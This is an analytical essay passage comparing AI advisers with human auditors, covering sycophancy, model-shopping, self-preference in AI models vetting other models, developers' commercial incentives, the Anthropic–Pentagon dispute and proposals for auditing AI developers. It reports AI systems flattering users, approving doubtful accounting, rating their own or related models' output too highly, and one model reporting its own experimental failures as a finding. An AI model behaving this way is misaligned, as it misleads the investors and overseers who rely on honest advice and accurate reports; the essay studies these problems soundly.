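A company that wants a lenient auditor has to find one and disclose the change if it dismisses its current auditor, but it can put the same question to four AI models in an afternoon and keep the most convenient answer. It can also keep asking the same model. If each new conversation starts afresh, the model has no record of the earlier attempts, which a human adviser would remember. A model that approves the December booking 20 per cent of the time then has a 67 per cent chance of approving it at least once in five attempts.

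The principal can also write the model's instructions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used a standing instruction in an experiment on how users judge agreeable answers. It told the model to lead with agreement and to raise concerns gently, only after affirming the user's view. If the user objected, the model was to "treat that as a strong signal to revise your position toward theirs". A company could give its internal accounting assistant the same instruction, and employees using the assistant might never see it. Writing this down would be risky, though, because an investigator could later read it, and shopping among models may leave less evidence.

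Framing the facts is even easier. If the manager never mentions the January test, even an impartial model may give December as the answer. Auditors' clients also leave facts out, but auditors can ask for the contract and write to the customer. An AI adviser can do this only if the principal has given it access to the records. Otherwise it has to ask the right question, which the models in the legal test often failed to do.

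### When a model vets another model's work

An AI vetter may have no manager hoping for its approval. For example, one AI agent might prepare payments and accounting entries, and a second model might approve or block them. The danger here is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly.

A model may prefer its own work because it is better, so a simple comparison cannot prove self-preference. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI-written reviews of academic articles beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, so a judge that preferred the AI reviews would have been right. Researchers therefore need an outside standard. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a model gives its own answer with an independent judgment of the same answer.

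Self-preference often persists despite this kind of check. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. The Qwen model's answers came first in fewer than 1 per cent of judgments, yet Qwen rated them more favourably than the other judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8 per cent of the bias. The judges seem to favour a familiar kind of answer, whether or not they know who wrote it. This fits an explanation from earlier work, reported in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), that models give higher marks to text they find easy to predict.

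*UDA* (2025) found that the bias ranged from −38 to +90 per cent on one set of questions, so some models underrated themselves. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse.

Even the best recent models do work that needs checking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as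 a key finding about the models. A vetter that reads only the finished report, and reasons as GPT-6 Astra did, could easily accept that finding.

Using a different model from the same developer may not be enough. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to overrate answers from other models in their own families, though Llama and Mistral judges did not. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of family preference in nine of 12 pairings among models built on Qwen.

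Such a vetter resembles an accounting firm auditing systems that its own consultants installed. Two models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so the vetter may fail to detect the agent's errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 improper payments. An unrelated vetter that misses 10 per cent of them lets 100 through. If a related vetter misses half, it lets 500 through, even if it is just as good as the first at catching errors by agents unrelated to it.

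Zhang and colleagues dealt with this in their legal test by not letting AI judges score models made by their own developer. A company could apply the same rule to its vetters. But *Who Judges Matters* reviews evidence that judges also favour models that merely behave like them, so choosing a vetter from a different developer does not guarantee independence.

A company should also test a vetter on the kind of work it will check. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate an action as safer when it appears in the conversation as their own. Testing a model on other systems' actions can therefore make it look more reliable at checking its own work than it is.

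### What does not carry over from human advisers

A model has no job or income that depends on its answer, unlike a partner who gets 60 per cent of his income from his best client. The company that sells the model does have revenue to protect, but the model itself has no motive to hide last year's mistake to save its reputation, as an auditor might. Fear of punishment also restrains a partner, but nobody can fine a model or send it to prison. If a model is biased, someone has to retrain it, change its instructions or stop using it.

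This bias is much easier to measure in a model than in a person. With only 139 auditors, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman could barely detect a gap of eight percentage points. A developer could ask a model 5,000 accounting questions in neutral wording and another 5,000 in wording that signals the desired answer. If the model gave its approval in 20 per cent of the neutral cases and 22 per cent of the others, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 70 tests. The developer could also ask each question both ways, which isn't possible with an auditor who remembers the first version, and repeat the test after every update.

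The result holds only for the instructions used in the test, so it no longer applies if a principal later tells the model to lead with agreement. A bias that the test misses could also do more damage than one partner's poor judgment, because every company using the model gets the same bias at once.

Separating the evidence from the client's wishes is also easier with an AI model. A human reviewer can't forget having heard what the manager hopes for, but a company can give the contract and delivery records to a fresh copy of the model without the manager's message. This removes the hint about December, though it doesn't restore anything missing from the records.

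### Systems designed to refuse

Some legal scholars want developers to build the refusal into the system. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should obey human laws. *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier essay in the same project, defines such a system as one that rigorously complies with a defined set of laws as though they applied to it as they do to a person, whether or not its principal wants it to. If recording the $12 million in December would be fraud, the agent would refuse to make the entry even on a direct order. It would be a bouncer in Kraakman's sense, one the client could not tempt with more work. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that governments should verify this behaviour before they give AI agents any official power.

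The proposal also raises the question of what it means for software to have a legal duty. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) critiques the proposal's legal and technical basis and identifies the proposal's central innovation as a status that lets AI agents have duties without the full rights of a legal person.

A law-following agent is most useful against a principal who openly orders something illegal. Most auditing failures were less obvious. A manager who leaves out the January test makes a request that looks lawful. If the manager mentions the test but hopes for December, a sycophantic model may interpret the law as more permissive than it is. Developers would therefore have to reduce sycophancy for the refusal to work in doubtful cases.

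An agent's refusal, like any gatekeeper's, is less effective when the manager has alternatives. If one developer's agent refuses the entry and another's accepts it, the company can switch. A legal requirement covering every developer would make switching less useful, but a company that runs its own copy of a model might still be able to train the refusal out of it.

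## AI developers' commercial dependence on their customers

If a company replaces a strict agent with a more obliging one, the strict agent's developer loses revenue. How much that matters to the developer depends on who its customers are. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed figures in October 2026 when it applied to sell shares to the public.

### Who pays for the models

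Individuals use a model for free or pay a small subscription. Businesses mostly pay by use, and many build the model into their own products. A few very large buyers, including governments and cloud companies that resell the model, negotiate their own terms.

Sacra's *Anthropic*, a market-research profile that draws on the amended prospectus, gives figures for the year to September 2026, except for the five largest customers, whose figures cover nine months.

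| Anthropic's customers | How many | Share of revenue | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying less than $100,000 a year | about 40 million | 26% | about $230 a year |
| Paying $100,000 a year or more | more than 11,900 | 74% | about $2.2 million a year |
| The five largest, also included in the row above | 5 | about 25% | about $1.7 billion in nine months |

Anthropic's five largest customers provide an average of 5 per cent of its revenue each, whereas even Enron would have provided only about 1 per cent of Andersen's. No customer exceeded 10 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic was more dependent the year before, when two unnamed customers each provided 12 per cent, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026).

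Losing a customer matters less to a developer that is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026. At that pace, it would take about two weeks to replace a customer worth 5 per cent of revenue.

Anthropic depends more on cloud companies. Nearly half its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Fried 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). Customers who buy there could buy from Anthropic directly, so it would not lose all of them if it lost a marketplace. But the three companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and sell competing products.

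Less is public about OpenAI, which does not appear to have published what its largest customers pay. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites press reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and that about 81 per cent of its cost of revenue went to Microsoft. Those payments show dependence on a supplier rather than on customers.

Customers can also leave an AI developer faster than they can leave an auditor. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or end their contracts with little or no notice, while Anthropic has promised to pay for computing power years ahead. Suppose a customer pays $10 million a year and uses computing power that costs $4 million. Losing that customer would cost the developer $6 million if it could cancel the computing power, but the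 full $10 million if it still had to pay for it and could not use it. This quasi-rent gives the developer a strong reason to keep the customer happy.

For now the loss would probably be closer to $6 million. Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing power in the third quarter, which suggests that it could quickly have used any spare capacity. If demand slows, losing a customer will cost the company more.

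### A preference that most customers share

DeAngelo argues that an audit firm with many clients can refuse any one of them, but this holds only if the other clients would object to the firm giving way. If they want the same favour, the firm may lose nothing by granting it to all of them.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 business customers that each pay $1 million a year. If one customer demands a model that will approve doubtful accounting, the developer can refuse and lose at most 0.01 per cent of its revenue. But suppose 6,000 customers would prefer a more obliging model, 2,000 would prefer a stricter one and the rest don't care. If one in ten of the dissatisfied customers switches to a competitor, a strict model costs the developer $600 million a year in lost revenue and an obliging one costs $200 million.

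Dividing the same revenue among a million customers would not change the result, which depends on how many customers hold each preference and how readily they act on it. The strict model would become the better choice only if the 2,000 customers who want strictness were more than three times as likely to leave as the 6,000 who don't.

This can happen without any customer making a threat. The developer may notice only that one version of its model sells better, or it may train the model on users' ratings, which builds in their preference without any commercial decision. In his later account of auditing, Coffee likewise blames a preference that managers share, rather than pressure from one large client.

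Anthropic's prospectus gives one measure of how much revenue small customers can bring in together. The company estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. That is at least as much as one of its five largest customers pays on average, and Anthropic would have to give it up to enforce the rules fully. But Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this revenue to distillation, in which someone queries a model an immense number of times to train another one. Those customers want the model's answers but don't necessarily want them to be lenient.

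### Who would pay for an adviser that says no?

A company that would bear the loss itself has good reason to want a strict model. Suppose it receives 200 false invoices a year, each for $10,000. A model that misses half of them costs the company $1 million, and one that misses a tenth costs it $200,000. The company should be willing to pay up to $800,000 a year more for the stricter model, less the cost of wrongly blocking genuine invoices.

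The same company may want an obliging adviser for its accounts. If it books a $12 million sale too early, its investors bear most of the loss, and its managers may earn a bonus.

Legal liability can move some of that loss back to the company. If strict advice reduces the yearly chance of a $100 million judgment from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, it is worth $2 million a year. Large companies could easily afford it. Half the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and in the third quarter those companies' payments to Anthropic made up less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses. But the manager who chooses the model may have moved to another job by the time anyone sues.

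There is little evidence that businesses pay for strictness. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has become a favourite of business customers partly because of its focus on safety. But customers who value safety may be thinking of leaked data or cyberattacks rather than a model that contradicts a finance director.

Other evidence suggests that customers care more about performance. Companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. If performance matters most, a developer with a clearly better model could make it strict without losing many customers. When models perform about equally well, a customer could choose one because it is slightly more obliging.

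### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on the use of Claude. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) gives the company's version of events. The Department began using Claude in 2024 and in 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms prohibited, among other things, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

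In September 2025 the Department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic offered to relax its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where an error could kill soldiers or civilians, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can do with large amounts of personal information.

| Date (2026) | Event |
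|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept; otherwise he will declare it a supply-chain risk or take control of Claude under emergency production powers |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using its technology |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
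| 27 August | A federal court in California sets aside a parallel designation under a different law |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the main designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Anthropic and the Department of War disagreed about whether a supplier may set limits that the law does not. The Department has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose Anthropic prohibits, one of which is running autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive stressed that the company supported military work and had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks.

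The Department also argued that it could not rely on a supplier that might interfere. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations. He wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, and that this made him doubt the company would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. It said it has no access to Claude once the military has installed it, and cannot see how the military uses it or enforce the limits.

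By its own account, Anthropic could not have blocked a forbidden use as it happened. Its power as a gatekeeper lay in the contracts it was willing to sign and how it trained the next version. The appeals court thought this power was enough to create a risk, because the military would need new versions. The judges accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

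The Californian judge, Rita Lin, found instead that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Morse judged in November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case.

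Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but only in their personal capacities. Several technology trade associations also backed it, but the brief's list of supporters includes no competing developer under its own name. Competitors could hope to win the work Claude had been doing. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's ruling, pointed out that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Department's terms or risk the same designation. If every supplier faces that threat, the Department doesn't need to search for a lenient one.

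The contract was worth $100 million a year, about 2 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and the company's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. This supports DeAngelo's view that a firm with many customers can refuse one of them. It does not show that Anthropic lost no revenue by refusing, since nobody knows how much it would have earned otherwise.

The government also has more power than its fees alone would give it, because it can affect what other customers buy. No audit client has comparable power over its auditor's other clients. Hegseth at first announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that the formal letter covered only the use of Claude in the Department's own contracts. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that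 Anthropic still warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases.

The dispute provides little evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a request that most of its customers supported, because hardly any of its other customers want autonomous weapons. Refusing such a request would have put far more than 2 per cent of revenue at risk.

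### Cloud marketplaces and advertising

A cloud company that resells a model can reward or punish its developer by showing the model to customers more or less prominently, changing the price of computing power, or investing more. Like a finance director who moves consulting work elsewhere, it could do some of this without telling anyone why. There seems to be no public evidence that Amazon, Google or Microsoft has used this power to obtain a more lenient model, though they would have a reason to if their own customers wanted one.

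Marketplaces also make it easier for those customers to shop around. Claude competes with Google's Gemini on Google's cloud, so a company can switch models without finding a new supplier.

Advertising adds a paying customer whose interests differ from the user's. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free version and its cheaper Go subscription. Suppose a small-business owner asks ChatGPT whether she needs accounting software, and a software company pays to appear beside the answer. An honest "no" is worth less to the advertiser than a "yes", and so eventually to OpenAI, even if the advertisement is clearly labelled and does not affect that answer. Advertising revenue also grows with the time people spend on the service, which gives OpenAI a reason to favour answers they enjoy.

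Charging customers directly avoids dependence on advertisers but creates a different conflict of interest. About 79 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 depended on how much customers used its models. If a company asks a model whether to have AI agents rewrite its billing system, a "yes" may lead to millions of paid model calls. A law firm that bills by the hour has much the same interest in a deal going ahead. Whether this interest influences how developers train their models is unknown.

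### Selling both the agent and its vetter

Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes software, and is testing Claude Security, which looks for weaknesses in a customer's code and proposes fixes. A customer can therefore pay the same developer to write its code and to check it.

Suppose a company pays $900,000 a year for an agent and $100,000 for a vetter from the same developer. If the vetter keeps finding serious faults, the company may move the agent's work to a competitor, and the developer would lose the $900,000. This gives the developer a reason to make the vetter lenient. Audit firms that also sold consulting faced a similar conflict. The developer also has an opposite incentive, since a vetter that finds many faults is easier to sell, especially if a competitor's agent wrote the code.

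The conflict is probably less harmful here than in auditing, because the customer who pays for the check also suffers if the code fails. The customer can also test the vetter by planting known faults and counting how many it finds, which investors could not do with Andersen. The danger is greater when outsiders rely on the result, for example if a lender accepts the vetter's approval as proof that a borrower's payment records are sound.

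A company can avoid the conflict by buying its vetter from a different developer, but it would lose the convenience of a single supplier and perhaps a discount.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic chose most of its public commitments itself. It says it has never offered a model to any customer without a usage policy, which contractually limits what the customer may do. It also promised in a Super Bowl advertising campaign that Claude will stay free of advertisements.

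Anthropic's legal form requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the public benefit named in its charter, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect most of the board. These directors may find it easier to turn down revenue than directors chosen by investors.

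None of these commitments limits the share of Anthropic's revenue that can come from one customer, or stops Anthropic from selling a vetter to a company that uses its agents. Anthropic can also change its usage policy, whereas an audit firm cannot change the list of services that Congress has forbidden it to sell to its audit clients. Anthropic had already loosened the policy for national security customers before it refused to loosen it further.

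## Whether reputation can discipline the developer of an AI adviser

Anthropic can change most of its promises, so customers who rely on them are trusting it to care about its reputation. In theory, reputation keeps a firm's work honest if customers find out about bad work, blame the right firm and leave, and if losing them costs the firm more than it earned from the bad work. Each of these conditions applies differently when the adviser is a model that answers millions of people.

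### The temptation grows with the business

DeAngelo expected large audit firms to be more honest because a firm that approves one client's false accounts gains only that client's fees but risks losing those of all its other clients. A developer that trains a more obliging model gains a little revenue from many of its customers. Both this gain and the revenue it risks losing grow in proportion to its size, so being larger doesn't give it the same added reason to be honest.

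In the earlier example of a developer with 10,000 business customers, the obliging model brought in $400 million a year more than the strict one, or 4 per cent of the developer's revenue. Suppose this extra revenue and any revenue lost after exposure would have the same profit margin, and that the gain and the loss would last equally long. The developer then gains from the obliging model if the chance of exposure is below 4 per cent divided by the share of revenue that exposure would cost.

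| Revenue lost after exposure | Break-even probability of exposure |
|---|---|
| All of it, as at Andersen | 4% |
| 23%, ChuoAoyama's loss of clients | 17% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 2% | Above 100% |

In the last row, the developer gains even if exposure is certain. The 4 per cent is invented, but Andersen's break-even probability was only 0.7 per cent, because Enron was a small part of its business.

But a developer may lose a larger share of its customers than an audit firm would. After a bad audit, the firm can blame one partner or office, and most of its clients deal with someone else. A developer sells much the same model to everyone, so a customer who reads about a bad answer has reason to expect similar ones. The developer also trains the model centrally, so a salesperson with one large customer can't go easy on that customer the way an audit partner can with a client.

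### Finding a bad answer and blaming the right company

A model's mistakes are easier to find than an auditor's because the model repeats them. If 100,000 people get the same wrong answer to a tax question and one in 1,000 checks it with an accountant, 100 people will discover the mistake. Outsiders can also test a model on thousands of questions without seeing the developer's records, whereas they could not have tested Andersen by having it audit thousands of hypothetical companies like Enron. If a model gives a certain kind of bad answer once in every 1,000 questions, a researcher who asks 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

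But researchers see only the answers to their own questions. Real conversations are private, and a business may have given the model instructions that no researcher has read. The model can also change after the test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a correct finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks.

The people harmed may not know that a model was involved. The manager who wanted to book a $12 million sale in December has no reason to complain if the model agreed with him. Investors who later lose money never saw the conversation. Even if the conversation comes out in court, the developer can say, sometimes truthfully, that the manager left out the January test. And if the manager was using another company's accounting software, he may not know whose model was inside it.

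Customers who do blame the developer may have nowhere better to go, since competing models are often sycophantic too. If customers think every developer has the same fault, no developer loses much business over it. Some customers will also prefer a sycophantic model, as many participants did in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, so a reputation for helpfulness may be worth more to a developer than one for saying no.

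### OpenAI withdraws an over-agreeable model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The release began on a Thursday and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

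This was very fast by the standards of auditing. Enron's corrections, for example, went back four years. The speed supports the view that a fault in a popular model quickly becomes visible.

The cause is less encouraging. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial but may have combined to make the model sycophantic. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues later analysed a similar mechanism.

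Some of OpenAI's expert testers also warned before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this "the wrong call".

So customers' approval helped cause the problem and then helped persuade OpenAI to release the update. A developer that watches its customers' reactions closely may make its model more sycophantic, at least until the flattery is bad enough to embarrass the company. OpenAI reports that it looked at user feedback and internal signals before withdrawing the update, but it doesn't report that it was losing customers. It may have acted to protect its reputation or because it thought the model was harming people, and we can't tell which from this episode.

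The flattery was also obvious. If an update had instead raised the share of doubtful accounting treatments that the model approved from 20 to 22 per cent, users would probably not have noticed within a weekend, or at all. The flattery got past OpenAI's tests, and a change this subtle could have done so more easily.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy before each release, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users like the model, and to explain updates more fully. These promises address what went wrong, but outsiders can check only the last one themselves.

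### Lawsuits and 1.2 billion users

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states' main claim is that the company advertised its products as safe when they were harmful. The states say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, and private plaintiffs have filed more than a dozen. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it (*States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, Fortune, 2026).

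These are allegations, but they show that people can sometimes trace harm to a developer. The complaints draw on whistleblowers and OpenAI's admissions. They are weaker evidence about professional advice because, although they mention poor tax advice, most of their examples involve physical harm, which leaves an identifiable victim with a strong reason to sue. A shareholder who loses $50 because a company received bad accounting advice has much less reason to look for the cause.

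The suits could be expensive for OpenAI. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, points out that they followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. That is more than OpenAI's revenue in 2025. A penalty on that scale could change a developer's behaviour even if no customer left, but the reputational argument relies on customers, rather than the law, to discipline the developer.

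Customers do not appear to have left in large numbers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the withdrawal. The company put its total at 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* on 29 September 2026. The second figure may cover more products, but neither the GPT-4o episode nor the Florida suit stopped the growth.

OpenAI published the figure two weeks before the states sued, so the growth doesn't reflect how users reacted to the eight state suits. It also doesn't show how many users OpenAI would have had without the bad publicity. If the publicity had driven away 23 per cent of its potential users, the share of clients that ChuoAoyama lost, OpenAI would otherwise have had 1.56 billion users, and growth from 500 million to 1.2 billion would still have looked impressive.

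The number of weekly users is also a poor measure of trust. Many pay nothing, and someone who stops asking ChatGPT about tax but keeps using it to write emails still counts as a weekly user.

A better test would follow the same customers before and after an incident. Skinner and Srinivasan could do this in Japan because listed companies there name their auditors. Companies don't generally have to say which AI models they use, and a company that uses several can send its accounting questions to another developer's model without closing an account. A researcher would need records of what customers used each model for, and similar records from a competitor that had no incident.

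The Japanese case also suggests that an official penalty may matter more than an accusation, since many of ChuoAoyama's clients left only after the regulator suspended it. Florida has asked a court for a comparable restriction, which would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### A proposal to audit AI developers

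If customers can't see how a developer trains and tests its models, an outside auditor might check on their behalf. Developers already invite outsiders to do some testing, including METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. But *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that outsiders also check how the companies are run or whether they follow their own safety policies.

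Brundage and colleagues propose filling this gap with what they call frontier AI auditing. Auditors would use confidential information to check the safety and security claims of the developers with the most capable models. They would examine the whole company, including its staff, records and the models it uses internally. The audits would cover risks that include unintended errors that harm users, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

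The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first is current best practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading developers soon reach the second, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

Even a modest audit might have helped with GPT-4o. An auditor could have learned that OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before each release just by asking, without measuring the model's sycophancy.

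The proposed independence rules resemble those for company audits:

- Lead auditors hold no shares in the developer, and everyone else on the audit discloses theirs.
- The audit firm keeps consulting separate from auditing and does not depend heavily on one client.
- The fee does not depend on the result.
- People moving between developers and auditors wait for a period before taking up certain roles.
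- Standard contracts make it harder for a developer to shop for favourable terms.

Brundage and colleagues also want an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB. Several contributors work for organisations that would probably carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal, but they also ask for rules that would constrain those organisations.

Few people are available to do this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialised safety testers number only a few hundred worldwide, and that METR has between 21 and 50 staff. Many of the experts who understand these models used to work for the developers and still own shares they can't easily sell. Some exceptions to conflict-of-interest rules may therefore be necessary.

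### Illinois and Congress

Illinois became the first US state to require such audits when its governor signed a law in July 2026. From 2028, every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above a certain size must hire an independent auditor each year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that California and New York ask large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but do not require an audit.

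The Illinois audit checks whether a developer follows its own plan for managing catastrophic risks. It doesn't assess whether the model gives honest accounting advice, so a developer could pass every year even if its model agreed with every finance director who used it. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines catastrophic risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

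The bill's audit provisions let the developer choose and pay the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The lead auditor must sign the report. But the provisions do not limit how much of the auditor's income can come from one developer, ban the auditor from selling consulting to the developer it audits, or require the developer to explain why it dismissed an auditor.

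The developer may also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the report before publishing it, though it must generally explain why. A company, by contrast, cannot edit a bad audit opinion before investors read it. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that state officials have no explicit right to the developer's full report.

The Illinois law sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher fine is about 0.02 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, so a bad report would cost a large developer little unless it frightened customers, investors or insurers.

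In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill under which the Commerce Department's AI standards centre would license private verifiers. Each large developer would have to hire at least one. The centre could revoke a licence for a serious failure of independence, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office. But the draft would protect verifiers from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. A careless verifier could lose its licence and its reputation, but would not face the liability that Kraakman thought some gatekeepers needed.

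Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office argues for private verifiers in *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act* (2026) on the grounds that they can adapt faster than a federal regulator. That may be true, but unlike a regulator, a private verifier has to worry that the developer will hire someone else next year.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require only "very large" developers to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the thresholds at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI. In September, OpenAI endorsed the bill's audit requirement, its first support for a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI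 backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company that believes it is safer than people think has good reason to want a certificate, but OpenAI would also be choosing its own verifier.

Congress has made little visible progress on the bill. LegiScan's September record, *US HB9925* (2026), lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to speed up two AI safety bills, while leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

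### Who would choose and pay the auditors?

In Illinois and under both federal proposals, the developer hires its own auditor. Licensing can exclude incompetent or obviously compromised firms, but a developer can still pick the most lenient licensed firm. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an article for an accounting trade publication, Germer (2026) called the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argued that oversight would begin too late without "truly independent verification".

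These auditors could depend on one client far more than Andersen as a firm depended on Enron. An auditor whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get 17 per cent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat 10 or 15 per cent as the point at which one client threatens independence, and suggest that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. To keep a $5 million client at 10 per cent, an auditor would need $50 million in revenue. It could earn the rest from smaller AI companies or other work, but it might then have fewer specialists in the most capable models.

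Auditors can depend on a developer even if they take no money from it. Outside testers need early access to the next model, which developers currently grant voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues warn that testers may therefore feel pressure to soften their criticism. The Illinois bill gives the auditor a right to the materials it needs, but only after the developer has hired it, so an auditor worried about losing next year's contract still has a reason to go easy on the developer.

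*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that insurers, regulators, business customers or a levy on the industry could fund audits instead of the developer, but it doesn't choose between them. A levy of 0.1 per cent on OpenAI's 2025 revenue would have raised about $13 million, enough to employ 40 people at $325,000 each, which is within the range for METR's total headcount.

Insurers have a stronger reason than most to want an accurate audit, because they pay when a developer loses a lawsuit. But they care only about losses they have to cover. If investors misled by a company's accounts can't sue the developer whose model advised them, the insurer has little reason to pay an auditor to test that advice. A levy avoids this problem, because a regulator could spend it on testing for sycophancy as well as for catastrophic risks. The regulator would also have to assign the auditors itself, as Gujarat's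 pollution regulator does, because a developer that chose its own auditor could pick a lenient one even if the levy paid for the audit.
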